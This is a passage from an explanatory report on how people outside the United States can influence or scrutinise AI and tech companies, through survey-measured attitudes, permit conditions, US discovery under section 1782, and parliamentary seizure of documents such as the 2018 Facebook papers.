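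But European officials don't represent everyone outside America. Ipsos found that people in Asia and Latin America were, on average, more positive about AI than people in Europe and North America, so many might object to European rules that kept a product from them. This regional difference is uncertain, because Pew's survey found Brazil among the most worried countries, with 48% of respondents there more concerned than excited. The surveys' methods may account for part of the discrepancy, since Pew asked people which feeling was stronger and interviewed Brazilians face to face, while Ipsos surveys people online.

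Smaller countries can bargain with whatever a company needs from them, such as permits. Smith said that Microsoft had 872 permit applications under way in more than 40 countries when he last checked. A government could require a company to publish a data centre's water and electricity use as a condition of the permit, though it would learn little about the safety of the company's models that way.

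People abroad can also seek evidence through American courts. Under a federal law known as section 1782, someone involved in a foreign court case can ask a US judge to order a person or company in the judge's district to hand it over. The applicant needs a lawyer, and the judge can refuse. But an author suing a developer in Germany, for example, could use the law to seek records held in San Francisco.

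A parliament can sometimes get documents itself. In November 2018 a British parliamentary committee investigating Facebook learned that the head of Six4Three, an American software company suing Facebook, was visiting London with internal Facebook papers from the lawsuit. A California court had sealed them. The committee ordered him to hand them over and published about 250 pages the following month. Legislators from nine countries met in London that November to question Facebook together. They put out an empty chair for Mark Zuckerberg, who did not come.
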